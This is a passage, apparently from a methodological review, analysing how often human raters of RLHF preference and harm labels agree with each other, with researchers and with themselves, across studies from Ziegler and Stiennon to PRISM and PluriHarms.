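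A year later, several of the same researchers tried to bring raters' judgements closer to their own. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) asked raters to choose between two summaries of a Reddit post. New raters practised on a shared set of comparisons, and for some they were immediately shown which summary the researchers had preferred and why. The team kept raters who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. It answered raters' questions in a chat room and later dismissed the weakest raters.

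Stiennon and colleagues found that, on pairs of summaries from one small model, raters agreed with researchers 77 ± 2 per cent of the time, and researchers agreed with one another 73 ± 4 per cent of the time. Across the training data, raters agreed with one another 72 per cent of the time. The comparison of raters with researchers left out every case where either person was indifferent. The rate ranged from about 65 per cent for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons, between two samples from the same trained model, to about 85 per cent for the most proficient raters comparing a machine summary with the one the post's author had written.

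InstructGPT extended the method from summaries to many kinds of requests. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 raters, chosen partly for their agreement with the researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75 per cent. These raters agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5 per cent of the time. A separate group from the same vendors, who took no screening test, agreed with one another 77.3 ± 1.3 per cent of the time.

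Agreement was 4.7 percentage points higher among the unscreened raters, although one would expect screening to raise it. If the margins are accurate 95 per cent intervals, the difference is too large to be sampling error. The two groups may well have judged different material, because the unscreened raters produced none of the training data. The guidelines also changed, from putting helpfulness first when raters labelled training data to putting truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

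Anthropic took a more relaxed approach to collecting its HH ("helpful and harmless") data. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, selected raters for the quality of their conversations with the model, not for their agreement on labels, and let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers hoped that diverse data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter checking. When they later compared about 320 labels with their own judgements, they found about 63 per cent agreement, which they called poor.

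This figure describes agreement between researchers and raters, not agreement among raters. It is also imprecise, since with only 320 comparisons, sampling error alone produces a 95 per cent interval of about ±5 points. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model predicted its labels several percentage points less accurately than those in the full test set.

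### Several labels for every pair

Most comparisons in the OpenAI projects had only one label, so the agreement rates came from the small portion that more than one person labelled. Two later projects collected several labels for every comparison.

Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *HREF*, collected four labels for each of 1,752 pairs to test automatic judges against people. They recruited 16 raters from 50 candidates with a test that required at least nine correct choices on ten easy pairs. A rater matched the most common choice of the other three 67.0 per cent of the time, compared with 48.2 per cent for a random choice. The rate ranged from 59.5 per cent for open questions to 74.3 per cent for reasoning about numerical data.

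Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is much larger, with 40,476 samples and more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Raters needed relevant degrees for science questions, work experience in software engineering for code and fluency for other languages. The paper reports agreement as a weighted kappa of 0.890.

The last column of the table below gives agreement beyond chance. Except for Wang and colleagues' kappa, the values come from applying the kappa formula to the published rates. The calculation uses a chance agreement of 25 per cent for four options, 48.2 per cent for Lyu and colleagues, and 50 per cent for the rest.

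| Source | Who was compared | What they judged | Ties | Agreement | Beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Researcher with researcher | Best of four outputs | Not offered | About 60% | 0.47 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Rater with researcher | Best of four cheerful continuations | Not offered | 38% | 0.17 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Rater with researcher | Best of four Reddit summaries | Not offered | 46% | 0.28 |
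| Stiennon and colleagues | Rater with researcher | Two summaries from one model | Left out | 77 ± 2% | 0.54 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researcher with researcher | Two summaries from one model | Left out | 73 ± 4% | 0.46 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Rater with rater | Two summaries, training data | Left out | 72% | 0.44 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened rater with screened rater | Answers to varied requests | Encouraged | 72.6 ± 1.5% | 0.45 |
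| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened rater with unscreened rater | Answers to varied requests | Encouraged | 77.3 ± 1.3% | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues | Rater with researcher | Two replies in a conversation | Weakest preferences left out | About 63% | 0.26 |
| Lyu and colleagues | Rater with majority of three others | Two answers, eleven kinds of request | Allowed, 4.9% of labels | 67.0% | 0.36 |
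| Wang and colleagues | Rater with rater, after removal of outliers | Two answers, six-point scale | Not offered | – | 0.89 (weighted) |

Stiennon and colleagues give margins of one standard error, which need doubling before they can be compared with the 95 per cent intervals of Ouyang and colleagues. Their 73 ± 4 per cent then becomes 73 ± 8 per cent. That range includes every other two-way percentage in the table except Bai and colleagues' 63 per cent, though Lyu and colleagues' 67.0 per cent is only narrowly inside it.

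### Why the rows are not comparable

James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, warns that scores depend on the task and the data and are not always comparable across metrics. Differences in chance agreement are the easiest to correct. The researchers in the 2019 and 2020 studies had nearly the same kappas, 0.47 and 0.46, although they agreed 60 and 73 per cent of the time. The 2019 researchers chose among four outputs and the 2020 researchers between two, so the 2020 researchers were more likely to agree by chance.

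Ties are harder to adjust for. Leaving them out removes the pairs on which people are most likely to disagree. In the invented project whose raters agreed 58 per cent of the time, a quarter of the pairs were almost equal in quality. Dropping those pairs would raise agreement to 61 per cent without any change in the raters. Counting a tie as a separate label can lower agreement, because two people who both see hardly any difference between the answers count as disagreeing if one declares a tie and the other picks an answer. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties in the rankings, but where they give their agreement rates, they do not say how they counted ties.

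How close the answers are in quality probably matters more than either of these factors. In the Bradley–Terry model, a score gap of 1 means that 73 per cent of raters choose the better answer, and two raters then agree 0.73² + 0.27² = 61 per cent of the time. With a gap of 2, 88 per cent choose it and agreement rises to 79 per cent. The same raters' agreement can therefore differ by 18 points depending on which answers they compare, which is more than the whole range of two-way rates in the table. Stiennon and colleagues saw a similar effect in their own judgements, agreeing about 65 per cent of the time on two samples from one trained model and about 80 per cent when comparing a machine summary with a human one.

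Projects build their pairs in different ways. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs, including the best answer against the worst. Lyu and colleagues compared answers from 32 models with those of one strong model. Older agreement rates may also be a poor guide to current labelling. Bai and colleagues expected the best answer to become harder to identify as answers improved, and their reward model was less accurate on pairs in which both answers scored highly.

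Agreement also depends on the mix of requests. In Lyu and colleagues' data, agreement was 62.6 per cent for brainstorming and 66.3 per cent for free generation, compared with 71.9 per cent for questions about a supplied text. Brainstorming and free generation made up about 57 per cent of the requests in Ouyang and colleagues' data, so a project with more questions about supplied texts could report higher agreement even if its raters were no more careful.

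Lyu and colleagues' 67.0 per cent also slightly overstates agreement between individual raters, because a majority of three is more consistent than a single person. If we ignore the few ties, it corresponds to agreement of between 62 and 67 per cent for two individual raters, depending on how evenly the disagreement is spread over the pairs. The closest counterpart in Stiennon and colleagues' work is the 77 per cent agreement they found between researchers and the majority of three raters, not their 72 per cent.

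Screening raters with a test on easy pairs raises agreement by removing careless people. Screening them for agreement with the researchers also removes careful people whose preferences differ from the researchers', so the remaining raters agree more partly because they are more alike. Bai and colleagues used neither test. Their raters had also written the requests themselves and knew what they wanted from the conversation, while the researchers had to infer it from the text, which gave the two groups another reason to differ.

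### The kappa of 0.89

HelpSteer3-Preference appears to have far higher agreement than the rest, but Wang and colleagues selected its labels in a way that can inflate agreement. Each sample had three to five labels, and they kept the three that agreed most closely. They then discarded the sample if those three still lay more than two points apart, or if any rater had declared both answers invalid. In the extreme case where five raters each toss a coin to choose between two answers, at least three will always make the same choice, so keeping the three labels that agree most would produce perfect agreement by chance alone.

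Wang and colleagues attribute their high kappa to strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outliers and disputed samples. It measures the consistency of the cleaned data, and the agreement between two raters before cleaning must have been lower.

The weighting can also give two raters who prefer the same answer the same penalty as two who prefer different answers. Raters chose from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and the kappa's penalty is the square of the difference between two labels. If one rater says the first answer is slightly better and another says the second is, their labels are −1 and 1, and the penalty is 2² = 4. If both prefer the second answer, one slightly and one strongly, their labels are 1 and 3, and the penalty is again 4.

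Kappa also depends on how widely the labels are spread. Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.896 for general requests and 0.857 for requests in languages other than English. The lower kappa seems to reflect milder verdicts rather than less consistent ones. Raters chose "slightly better" more often for the other languages, and the overall preferences had a standard deviation of 1.70, compared with 2.04 for general requests. The typical squared difference between two raters, estimated from these figures, is roughly 0.9 in both cases.

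### Raters against researchers

A rate of agreement between raters and researchers, such as Bai and colleagues' 63 per cent, is a poor guide to how often raters agree among themselves. Suppose the researchers always agree with one another. If each rater departs from their choice at random 37 per cent of the time, two raters agree 0.63² + 0.37² = 53 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. If the raters also always agree with one another, but differ from the researchers on 37 per cent of the pairs, the raters agree 100 per cent of the time. Any rate between 53 and 100 per cent is also possible.

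If the researchers' choices are the standard, the raters in the first case are very noisy, while those in the second have no noise and all their error is bias. More raters would help a great deal in the first case but not at all in the second. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) reports about 70 per cent consistency between raters and domain experts, which leaves the same uncertainty. For a choice between two answers, that figure is compatible with anywhere from 58 to 100 per cent agreement among the raters.

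Comparing agreement between groups is far more informative when the rates within each group are also known. If raters and researchers make the same choices on average, they should disagree across groups about as often as within them. Stiennon and colleagues' figures fit this well. In the training data, raters agreed with one another 72 per cent of the time and with researchers an estimated 73 ± 3 per cent, while researchers agreed with one another 73 ± 4 per cent of the time on a smaller set of pairs. By this measure, there was no visible gap between the trained raters and the researchers. In the 2019 study, researchers agreed with one another 60 per cent of the time but with raters only 38 or 46 per cent. The raters may have been careless or had a different idea of quality. The success of the copied summaries suggests that different ideas of quality explain at least part of the drop.

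### One rate, opposite explanations

Even an agreement rate that compares raters only with each other can have opposite explanations. One example is the 72.6 per cent agreement among InstructGPT's screened raters, assuming every judgement is a choice between two answers.

Suppose first that one answer in each pair really is better, and that each rater independently picks the wrong one with probability $e$. Two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong:

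$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.726$$

Rearranging gives $2e(1-e) = 0.274$, and the solution below one half is

$$e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 2 \times 0.274}}{2} = \frac{1 - 0.672}{2} = 0.164$$

If two raters are each right 83.6 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 69.9 per cent of comparisons (0.836²) and both are wrong on 2.7 per cent (0.164²), so they agree on 72.6 per cent. They disagree on the other 27.4 per cent, but only 16.4 per cent of the labels are wrong, because a mistake by either rater can cause a disagreement.

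Now suppose that nobody makes mistakes. Every rater would choose the same answer if asked again, but on every pair 83.6 per cent of raters prefer one answer and 16.4 per cent prefer the other. Two raters picked at random both belong to the majority 69.9 per cent of the time and both to the minority 2.7 per cent of the time. They again agree 72.6 per cent of the time, even though every label matches its rater's actual preference.

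Another possibility is that everyone agrees on 45.2 per cent of the pairs, while the answers in the other 54.8 per cent are so alike that raters choose at random. Agreement is then 45.2 + 27.4 = 72.6 per cent. The table compares the three explanations, and its last column shows how often a further rater would match the majority of three.

| Explanation | Wrong labels | Two raters agree | Same rater agrees on a repeat | Rater matches majority of three |
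|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer is better, raters slip at random | 16.4% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 78.8% |
| No errors, raters split 84 to 16 | 0% | 72.6% | 100% | 78.8% |
| Full agreement on some pairs, random choice on the rest | 0% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 72.6% |

Real projects probably contain some of each. Raters can also make mistakes that they would repeat if asked again, such as believing a false claim in one of the answers.

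The first two explanations also show that inter-rater agreement is not an upper limit on a reward model's accuracy, and James also cautions against treating it as one. A model that always picked the better answer, or the majority's favourite, would match 83.6 per cent of individual labels. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models matched the labels of the raters they had learned from 72.4 per cent of the time. That is close to the rate at which two raters agree, but the models may not have learned everything they could from the labels.

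Stiennon and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence against the explanation based on random choice. Where they had enough labels, taking the majority choice of three raters instead of one rater's choice raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. If all the disagreement came from coin-tosses between equally good summaries, agreement would stay at 72 per cent. If it came from random slips, or from preferences that split in the same proportion on every pair, agreement would rise to about 78 per cent, assuming the researchers chose like any other rater. The result suggests that in most disputed pairs, one summary was the favourite among raters. But the margins of error on the study's other rates are several points wide, so a gain of 5 points is not strong evidence. The gain also cannot show whether the raters outside the majority had slipped or preferred the other summary,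 since both explanations predict the same gain.

A lack of skill or care among hired raters does not fully explain the disagreement. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one they themselves judged to be good, and they helped write the instructions, yet they agreed with one another hardly more often than their raters did. Recruiting better raters can bring ratings closer to the researchers' standard, but it cannot produce a single standard if the researchers do not share one.

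The researchers agreed in about 95 per cent of cases when they discussed the comparisons with each other. In some of these discussions, one person may have pointed out a detail the other had missed, which would mean the original disagreement involved a mistake. In others, someone may have given way on a matter of taste, which would hide a lasting difference. An agreed verdict looks the same in both cases. Having each researcher judge the same pairs twice, alone, would be a better way to tell mistakes from lasting differences.

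## Occasion noise: the same rater asked twice

Researchers seldom ask a rater to judge the same case twice. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) searched the main archive of papers on natural language processing. Of more than 80,000 papers, only 56 (less than 0.07 per cent) reported intra-rater agreement. Many of the others had no need to measure it, but the number is still very low. Over half of the 56 dealt with machine translation.

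The few available results suggest that people who label text often contradict themselves, sometimes almost as often as they contradict each other. It is less clear how far this applies to preference labels, because the most direct evidence comes from ten people.

### Four language tasks, two weeks apart

Abercrombie and colleagues also ran their own test, in which paid raters labelled 50 items from each of four existing data sets twice, two weeks apart. In two tasks about social meaning, raters judged whether a post was offensive and whether a text was positive, negative or objective. In two tasks about language itself, they judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and whether a word such as "it" referred to anything (in "it is raining", it does not). Thirty raters started, and 16 finished both rounds of all four tasks.

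The last column of the table shows the share of disagreement between raters that is due to occasion noise, calculated as the raters' disagreement with themselves divided by their disagreement with one another.

| Task | Same rater agrees | Two raters agree | Share due to occasion noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 74.4% | 68.3% | 81% |
| Sentiment | 69.2% | 63.6% | 85% |
| Entailment (does one sentence follow from another?) | 72.6% | 58.6% | 66% |
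| Anaphora (does the word refer to anything?) | 80.5% | 76.2% | 82% |
| All four | 74.2% | 66.7% | 77% |

Overall, raters disagreed with themselves on 25.8 per cent of the items and with one another on 33.3 per cent, so self-disagreement was about 77 per cent as common as disagreement between raters. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023) found almost the same self-agreement in an earlier study, *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*. They had raters label hate speech in English and German twice, and the average rater gave the same label 74.5 per cent of the time. The researchers had expected raters to be less stable in a second language, but found no such effect.

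The 77 per cent figure cannot be applied directly to preference data, because Abercrombie and colleagues deliberately chose items on which the original raters had disagreed. That choice can raise or lower occasion noise's share of disagreement. In the invented project described earlier, the share was 62 per cent. Keeping only the pairs on which two raters disagree half the time would lower it to 57 per cent, because this drops the factual pairs, where all disagreement comes from slips. If a small minority with firm views had caused the disagreement on the factual pairs, dropping those pairs would raise the share instead.

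The share also depends heavily on the task. It ranged from 66 to 85 per cent across the four tasks, even though the same 16 people did them all. None of the tasks involved judging which of two answers is better.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that comparing intra-rater and inter-rater agreement would show why raters disagree about an item. If raters agree with themselves but not with one another, the item should be a matter of perspective. If they agree with neither themselves nor one another, it should be ambiguous or difficult. To check this, two researchers labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their labels were not significantly related to the agreement rates, and the researchers agreed poorly with each other, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47. The small sample may be part of the reason, since with 16 raters an item's intra-rater agreement has a standard error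 of about 11 percentage points.

### Preference labels after three days

The most direct evidence on preference labels comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like an assistant to use what it has stored about them. Participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history. The same model wrote both, one with access to the participant's personal details and one without. Participants could call either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or rate the two about the same.

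Ten participants came back three days later and judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68.0 per cent.

| First judgement | Same answer preferred on the repeat |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

Without ties, a rater who picks a favourite answer 80 per cent of the time would repeat their choice 68 per cent of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. But the study allowed ties. None of the 75 pairs was rated a tie the first time, but a rater who said "about the same" the second time counted as having changed their choice. Ties made up 18 per cent of the judgements in the study's cleaned data, so complete reversals may have been much less common than the 32 per cent of choices that changed.

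The sample is also small. The 68.0 per cent figure has a margin of about ±11 points from sampling error alone, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because the 75 judgements come from only ten people. The 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction, but it could easily arise by chance in groups of 46 and 29.

The researchers had also used a language model to narrow 100 candidate pairs per participant to the 15 whose answers differed most in substance because of the stored details. Raters may be less stable when comparing two similar samples from one model. However, two answers can differ greatly in content and still be about equally good.

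The study cannot show what share of disagreement is due to occasion noise, because each participant judged answers to their own questions, so there is no inter-rater rate for comparison. Using a rate from another project does not work, because the share comes out at 97 per cent with the rate from Lyu and colleagues' data and at an impossible 117 per cent with the rate for InstructGPT's screened raters.

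Because raters were inconsistent in their slight preferences, the researchers tested their reward model only on "much better" labels. This probably helps, but raters also failed to repeat about a quarter of those choices.

### Four kinds of response

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether a label expresses a preference before deciding how to combine it with others. They distinguish four types of response and illustrate them with scores from PRISM, a data set in which people talked to AI models and scored the replies on a 100-point scale. In each example, a single rater gave different scores to the same reply.

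| Type | What lies behind the score | Example | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only a wish to complete the task | 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly reply to "Hello" | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
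| Measurement artifact | A fault in the process, such as an unread reply | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real view, which may not be fully settled | 63 and 85 for agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | Use it for training |

Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which one rater gave different scores to the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. They counted 25 (57 per cent) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine preference.

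These shares do not measure how common non-attitudes are in preference data, because all 44 cases were chosen for having scores that differed by at least 15 points. A rater who gave the greeting 90 every time would not be among them. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it impossible to estimate how often any of the types occurs in general.

The classification also depends on how Ghafouri and colleagues read each exchange. One criterion was whether they could think of a plausible preference someone might hold about it. They classed all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but this almost follows from the criterion. A rater who moved the slider carelessly, or who did not know what a score for a greeting meant, could produce the same 10, 50 and 100. They concede that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently and that nobody can observe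 the mental states directly.

Some of the 44 cases may not involve two occasions. After the opening message, PRISM showed participants two replies from the same model side by side, and the two can be identical. One prompt, from a conversation about slavery, is "Do you want to change the topic?" A person is unlikely to have typed this in two conversations and received the same reply both times, so the scores of 90 and 59 for this reply may come from one screen.

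A rater's scores can vary from day to day while their choices stay the same. Someone who scores a friendly greeting at 10 one day and 100 another might still prefer it to a rude one every time.

### Two different rates for PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues also used a broader measure of inconsistency. They paired closely similar prompts from the same rater and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores for the replies differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9 per cent) were inconsistent, yet they also report that the median rater was inconsistent on 56.4 per cent of their pairs.

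The 56.4 per cent figure probably comes from a much larger set of pairs, the 43,933 covered by a robustness check in the same paper. That check uses the same threshold for similar prompts and finds 54.9 per cent of the pairs inconsistent. Both figures could also be true of the same data if a few raters had many consistent pairs, which would lower the pooled rate without affecting the median.

The average difference between scores, which Ghafouri and colleagues give as 23.7 points for PRISM, points to the same explanation. If that average came from the 683 pairs, and all 547 consistent pairs differed by almost 15 points, the most the definition allows, the 136 inconsistent pairs would still have to differ by about 59 points on average. The 44 cases they examined closely differed by only 35.

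Both rates include more than changes of mind. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies. In the other 71, the rater scored two different replies and may have had good reason to score them differently. PRISM sent each participant's opening message to several models, so a search for similar prompts will find many pairs of different replies to the same message. The 56.4 per cent may therefore be largely due to people preferring one reply to another, which is what preference data are supposed to record.

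### Inconsistency and milder harm ratings

In the second data set, PluriHarms, raters scored how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. They never saw the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared scores for seven pairs of similar prompts. In 240 of 673 comparisons (35.7 per cent), a rater's two scores differed by at least 15 points.

Only three of the seven pairs contained the same request in different words. In the other four, Ghafouri and colleagues expected one prompt to score higher. For example, raters gave an average of 51 to a question about pupils' personal details and 28 to one about how a school records grades. These four pairs produced about two thirds of the 240 differences.

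The three equivalent pairs provide better evidence. A rater's two scores were within 15 points in 70.8 per cent of these comparisons and more than 30 points apart in 16.7 per cent. In the most extreme case, a rater gave 100 to one request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. But the average scores for these two requests also differed, at 80 and 65. When raters as a group find one wording more alarming, that is a consistent effect of the wording, not occasion noise. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and other readers might see a real difference between them.

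Ghafouri and colleagues then looked at whether inconsistent raters were also more lenient. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{variance expected in a random set of the rater's scores}}$$

More consistent raters gave higher harm scores. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65, and the more consistent half scored prompts 13.2 points higher than the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgements tend to be lenient and so do not simply cancel out.

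However, the ratio compares scores for different prompts on the same theme, not repeated scores for the same prompt. Suppose one rater gives 90 to all five prompts about weapons, while another gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 according to how dangerous each seems. The first rater has a ratio of zero. The second has a much higher ratio and a lower average score of 60, but might give the same five scores a month later. The correlation may arise partly because raters who distinguish mild requests from serious ones give lower average scores than raters who treat a whole theme as harmful.

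This also affects the paper's finding that removing the more inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and counted each score above 50 as a vote for "harmful". An appendix lists 17 prompts whose verdict changed when only the more consistent half could vote, and 11 when only the less consistent half could. But removing the more lenient half of any group will change some close verdicts, whether or not those raters are consistent. The result therefore shows that the choice of raters matters for borderline prompts, not that the excluded raters gave unreliable scores.

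The paper's abstract also says that the removal shifts average scores by over 13 points, but that is the difference between the two halves. Removing one half would move the overall average by about half as much, 6.6 points.

### Studies that found stable judgements

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found much less occasion noise. Eight raters scored how similar pairs of AI answers were on a scale from 1 to 5. Each rater judged three pairs a second time, at least 12 items later and with the order of the answers reversed. Raters repeated their exact score in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. They never changed a score by more than one point, whereas two different raters differed by more than one point in 16 to 22 per cent of comparisons.

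Taken alone, these figures suggest that most of the larger disagreements came from lasting differences between raters, the opposite of what Abercrombie and colleagues' figures suggest. But with only 24 repeats, the true rate of larger changes could be as high as 12 per cent. At the study's average pace, 12 items take about nine minutes, so raters may have remembered some of their scores. Judging how similar two answers are may also be easier than judging which is better.

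High reliability figures can also describe the average of many judgements rather than individual raters. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which measures people's preferences about advertising in AI answers, repeatedly split its data into random halves and compared the preferences in each. The reliability was 0.975 when the adverts were labelled and 0.966 when they were not, where 1 would mean perfect agreement between the halves.

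This shows that the averages are reproducible, but individual raters could still change their minds often. If each of 400 labels has a 60 per cent chance of favouring answer A, the share that favours A will fall between 55 and 65 per cent about 95 times in 100. A second set of 400 labels would give a similar result even if many raters changed their answers.

### Why raters change their minds

When two answers are almost equally good, a small change in a rater's impression can reverse the choice. If the Bradley–Terry formula also describes one rater's repeated choices, the rater contradicts themselves half the time when the two scores are equal and 21 per cent of the time when they differ by 2. The lower repeat rate for slight preferences in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* fits this pattern, though the sample is too small to confirm it. Near-ties are unlikely to be the only cause of reversals,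 since raters also failed to repeat 26 per cent of their "much better" choices.

Presentation order has a smaller effect unless the rater leans heavily towards one position. Suppose that showing an answer first raises the chance of choosing it by $d$, and showing it second lowers the chance by $d$. If $p$ is the rater's chance of choosing answer A without any effect of order, and the project swaps the answers for the repeat, the rater's disagreement with themselves is

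$$(p+d)(1-p+d) + (1-p-d)(p-d) = 2p(1-p) + 2d^2$$

A lean of 10 percentage points therefore adds only 2 points of disagreement, while a lean of 20 points adds 8. Qiu and colleagues reversed the order of the answers, but their experiment provides little evidence about such a lean because similarity does not depend on order. A rater who favours the first position has no reason to change a similarity score when the answers are swapped.

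Fatigue is a plausible cause, but there is little direct evidence of how much it contributes. In *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, Amidei (2020) follows Krippendorff in warning that the extra work of repeat tests can make raters careless, distracted or less strict. He proposes looking for contradictions within a single round instead. If a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2, answer 2 to answer 3, and answer 3 to answer 1, no single ranking fits all three choices.

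Checking three pairwise choices for contradictions saves time but misses much inconsistency. Without ties, the choices have eight possible outcomes and six contain no contradiction, so a rater who clicks at random passes 75 per cent of the time. If ties are allowed, 13 of 27 outcomes pass, or 48 per cent. Amidei therefore considers the method unsuitable for tasks without ties. He also thinks it less appropriate for a broad criterion such as overall quality, because a rater might judge one pair on grammar and the next on fluency. The method cannot detect inconsistency in projects like InstructGPT, where raters rank the answers, because a ranked list cannot contain such a contradiction.

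There is clearer evidence of inattention. In PRISM, one rater gave scores of 91 and 50 to a reply that merely repeated the prompt, which suggests the rater had not read it properly. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of its 972 first-time judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other unusual behaviour.

But inattention probably does not account for most of the inconsistency. If it were the only cause of a self-agreement rate of 68 per cent, raters with otherwise firm preferences would have to choose at random 40 per cent of the time. (They would then pick their favourite 80 per cent of the time, including 20 per cent by luck, and two such choices would match 68 per cent of the time.) Qiu and colleagues included pairs of identical answers as an attention check, and raters gave the maximum similarity score in 46 of 48 cases. The same raters still changed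 a third of their repeated scores for overall similarity, though only by one point.

Abercrombie and colleagues' raters were all inconsistent to a similar degree, so a few careless people cannot explain these results either. Self-agreement ranged only from 67.5 to 81.5 per cent, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Each rater judged 200 items twice, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points. The raters were this inconsistent even though the researchers had admitted only people with a perfect approval record on the recruitment platform.

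Raters may also change their minds because they had no settled view. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on older research about surveys and decisions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Another political scientist, John Zaller, later argued that people hold many partly conflicting considerations about an issue and answer according to those that come to mind. The psychologist Paul Slovic wrote that people often construct their preferences when asked for them. In one of his experiments with Sarah Lichtenstein, people chose one option but put a higher value on the one they had rejected.

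This would explain why a rater might strongly prefer one answer on Monday and the other on Thursday. If one is thorough and the other easy to read, the choice depends on which quality the rater has in mind. The neutral reply about Kanye West could seem balanced on one reading and evasive on another. Unlike a random click, such a choice may still reveal something about what the rater values. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes more direct than answering a question about abstract preferences, so the problem may be smaller for preference labels than Converse's results suggest.

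A rater can be much less consistent on one part of a judgement than on another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "contact" or "return". The expert repeated the task three times per myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The segment boundaries were fairly stable, with kappas from 0.47 to 0.73, but the kappas for the functions were only 0.17 to 0.29. Unfamiliarity with the functions cannot explain this, because the expert had invented them. One person's reading of ancient myths is weak evidence about raters in general, but it suggests that careful experts can also change their interpretation of a text.

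### The interval between judgements

Raters are less likely to give the same answer twice as the interval between ratings grows. Abercrombie and colleagues describe two experiments that found this. Li and colleagues (2010) had people match words between a text and its translation, then repeat the task after one week, two weeks or a month. Consistency fell steadily over that period. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) found that ratings became less consistent as the interval grew from a few minutes to a few days.

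Fading memory and permanent changes in a rater's standards could both produce this decline. Neither experiment can separate the two, so the results do not identify a single correct interval.

Many published rates of self-agreement are probably too high. Of the 56 papers in Abercrombie and colleagues' review, 15 did not give enough information to work out the interval between ratings, and most of the others repeated items within the same session. The 68 per cent in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* was measured after only three days, so the participants may still have remembered some of their choices, particularly as the questions were their own.

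## Level and pattern noise: lasting differences between raters

Raters who never changed their minds would still disagree because of level noise and stable pattern noise. Level noise can be large when raters score single answers. Stable pattern noise matters more when they choose between two answers, but hardly any studies of preference labels have measured it separately from momentary slips.

### Severity in scores for quality and harm

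A rater may give high harm scores because she sees more harm than her colleagues do, or because she uses the scale differently. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) model these two causes separately. In their model, each answer has a true severity that nobody can observe directly. Each rater perceives it in her own way, then converts that perception into a score. Two raters may find an insult equally unpleasant, but one gives it the top score while the other reserves that score for instructions that could kill someone.

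A rater with a high average score can still be informative. Mishra and colleagues check whether a rater's higher scores go to answers that a reference group is more likely to call unsafe. If a rater uses only 3 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 4, but gives the 4s mostly to answers that others call unsafe and the 3s to those they call safe, she is harsh but can tell the answers apart. A rater who gives 3s and 4s at random could have the same average.

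Reliability measures differ in whether they count differences in raters' severity as disagreement. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compares AI judges with human experts on two measures, consistency and absolute agreement. If one judge scores three answers 2, 3 and 4 and another scores them 3, 4 and 5, their consistency is a perfect 1, but their absolute agreement is only 0.67. The AI judges in the study were systematically more lenient than the experts.

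A rater's severity cancels out when they compare two answers, but it still affects yes-or-no labels for harm. Suppose two raters both put an answer's harm at 5 out of 10. If one calls everything above 4 unsafe and the other everything above 6, they will disagree about this answer every time.

### An emoji study with three raters

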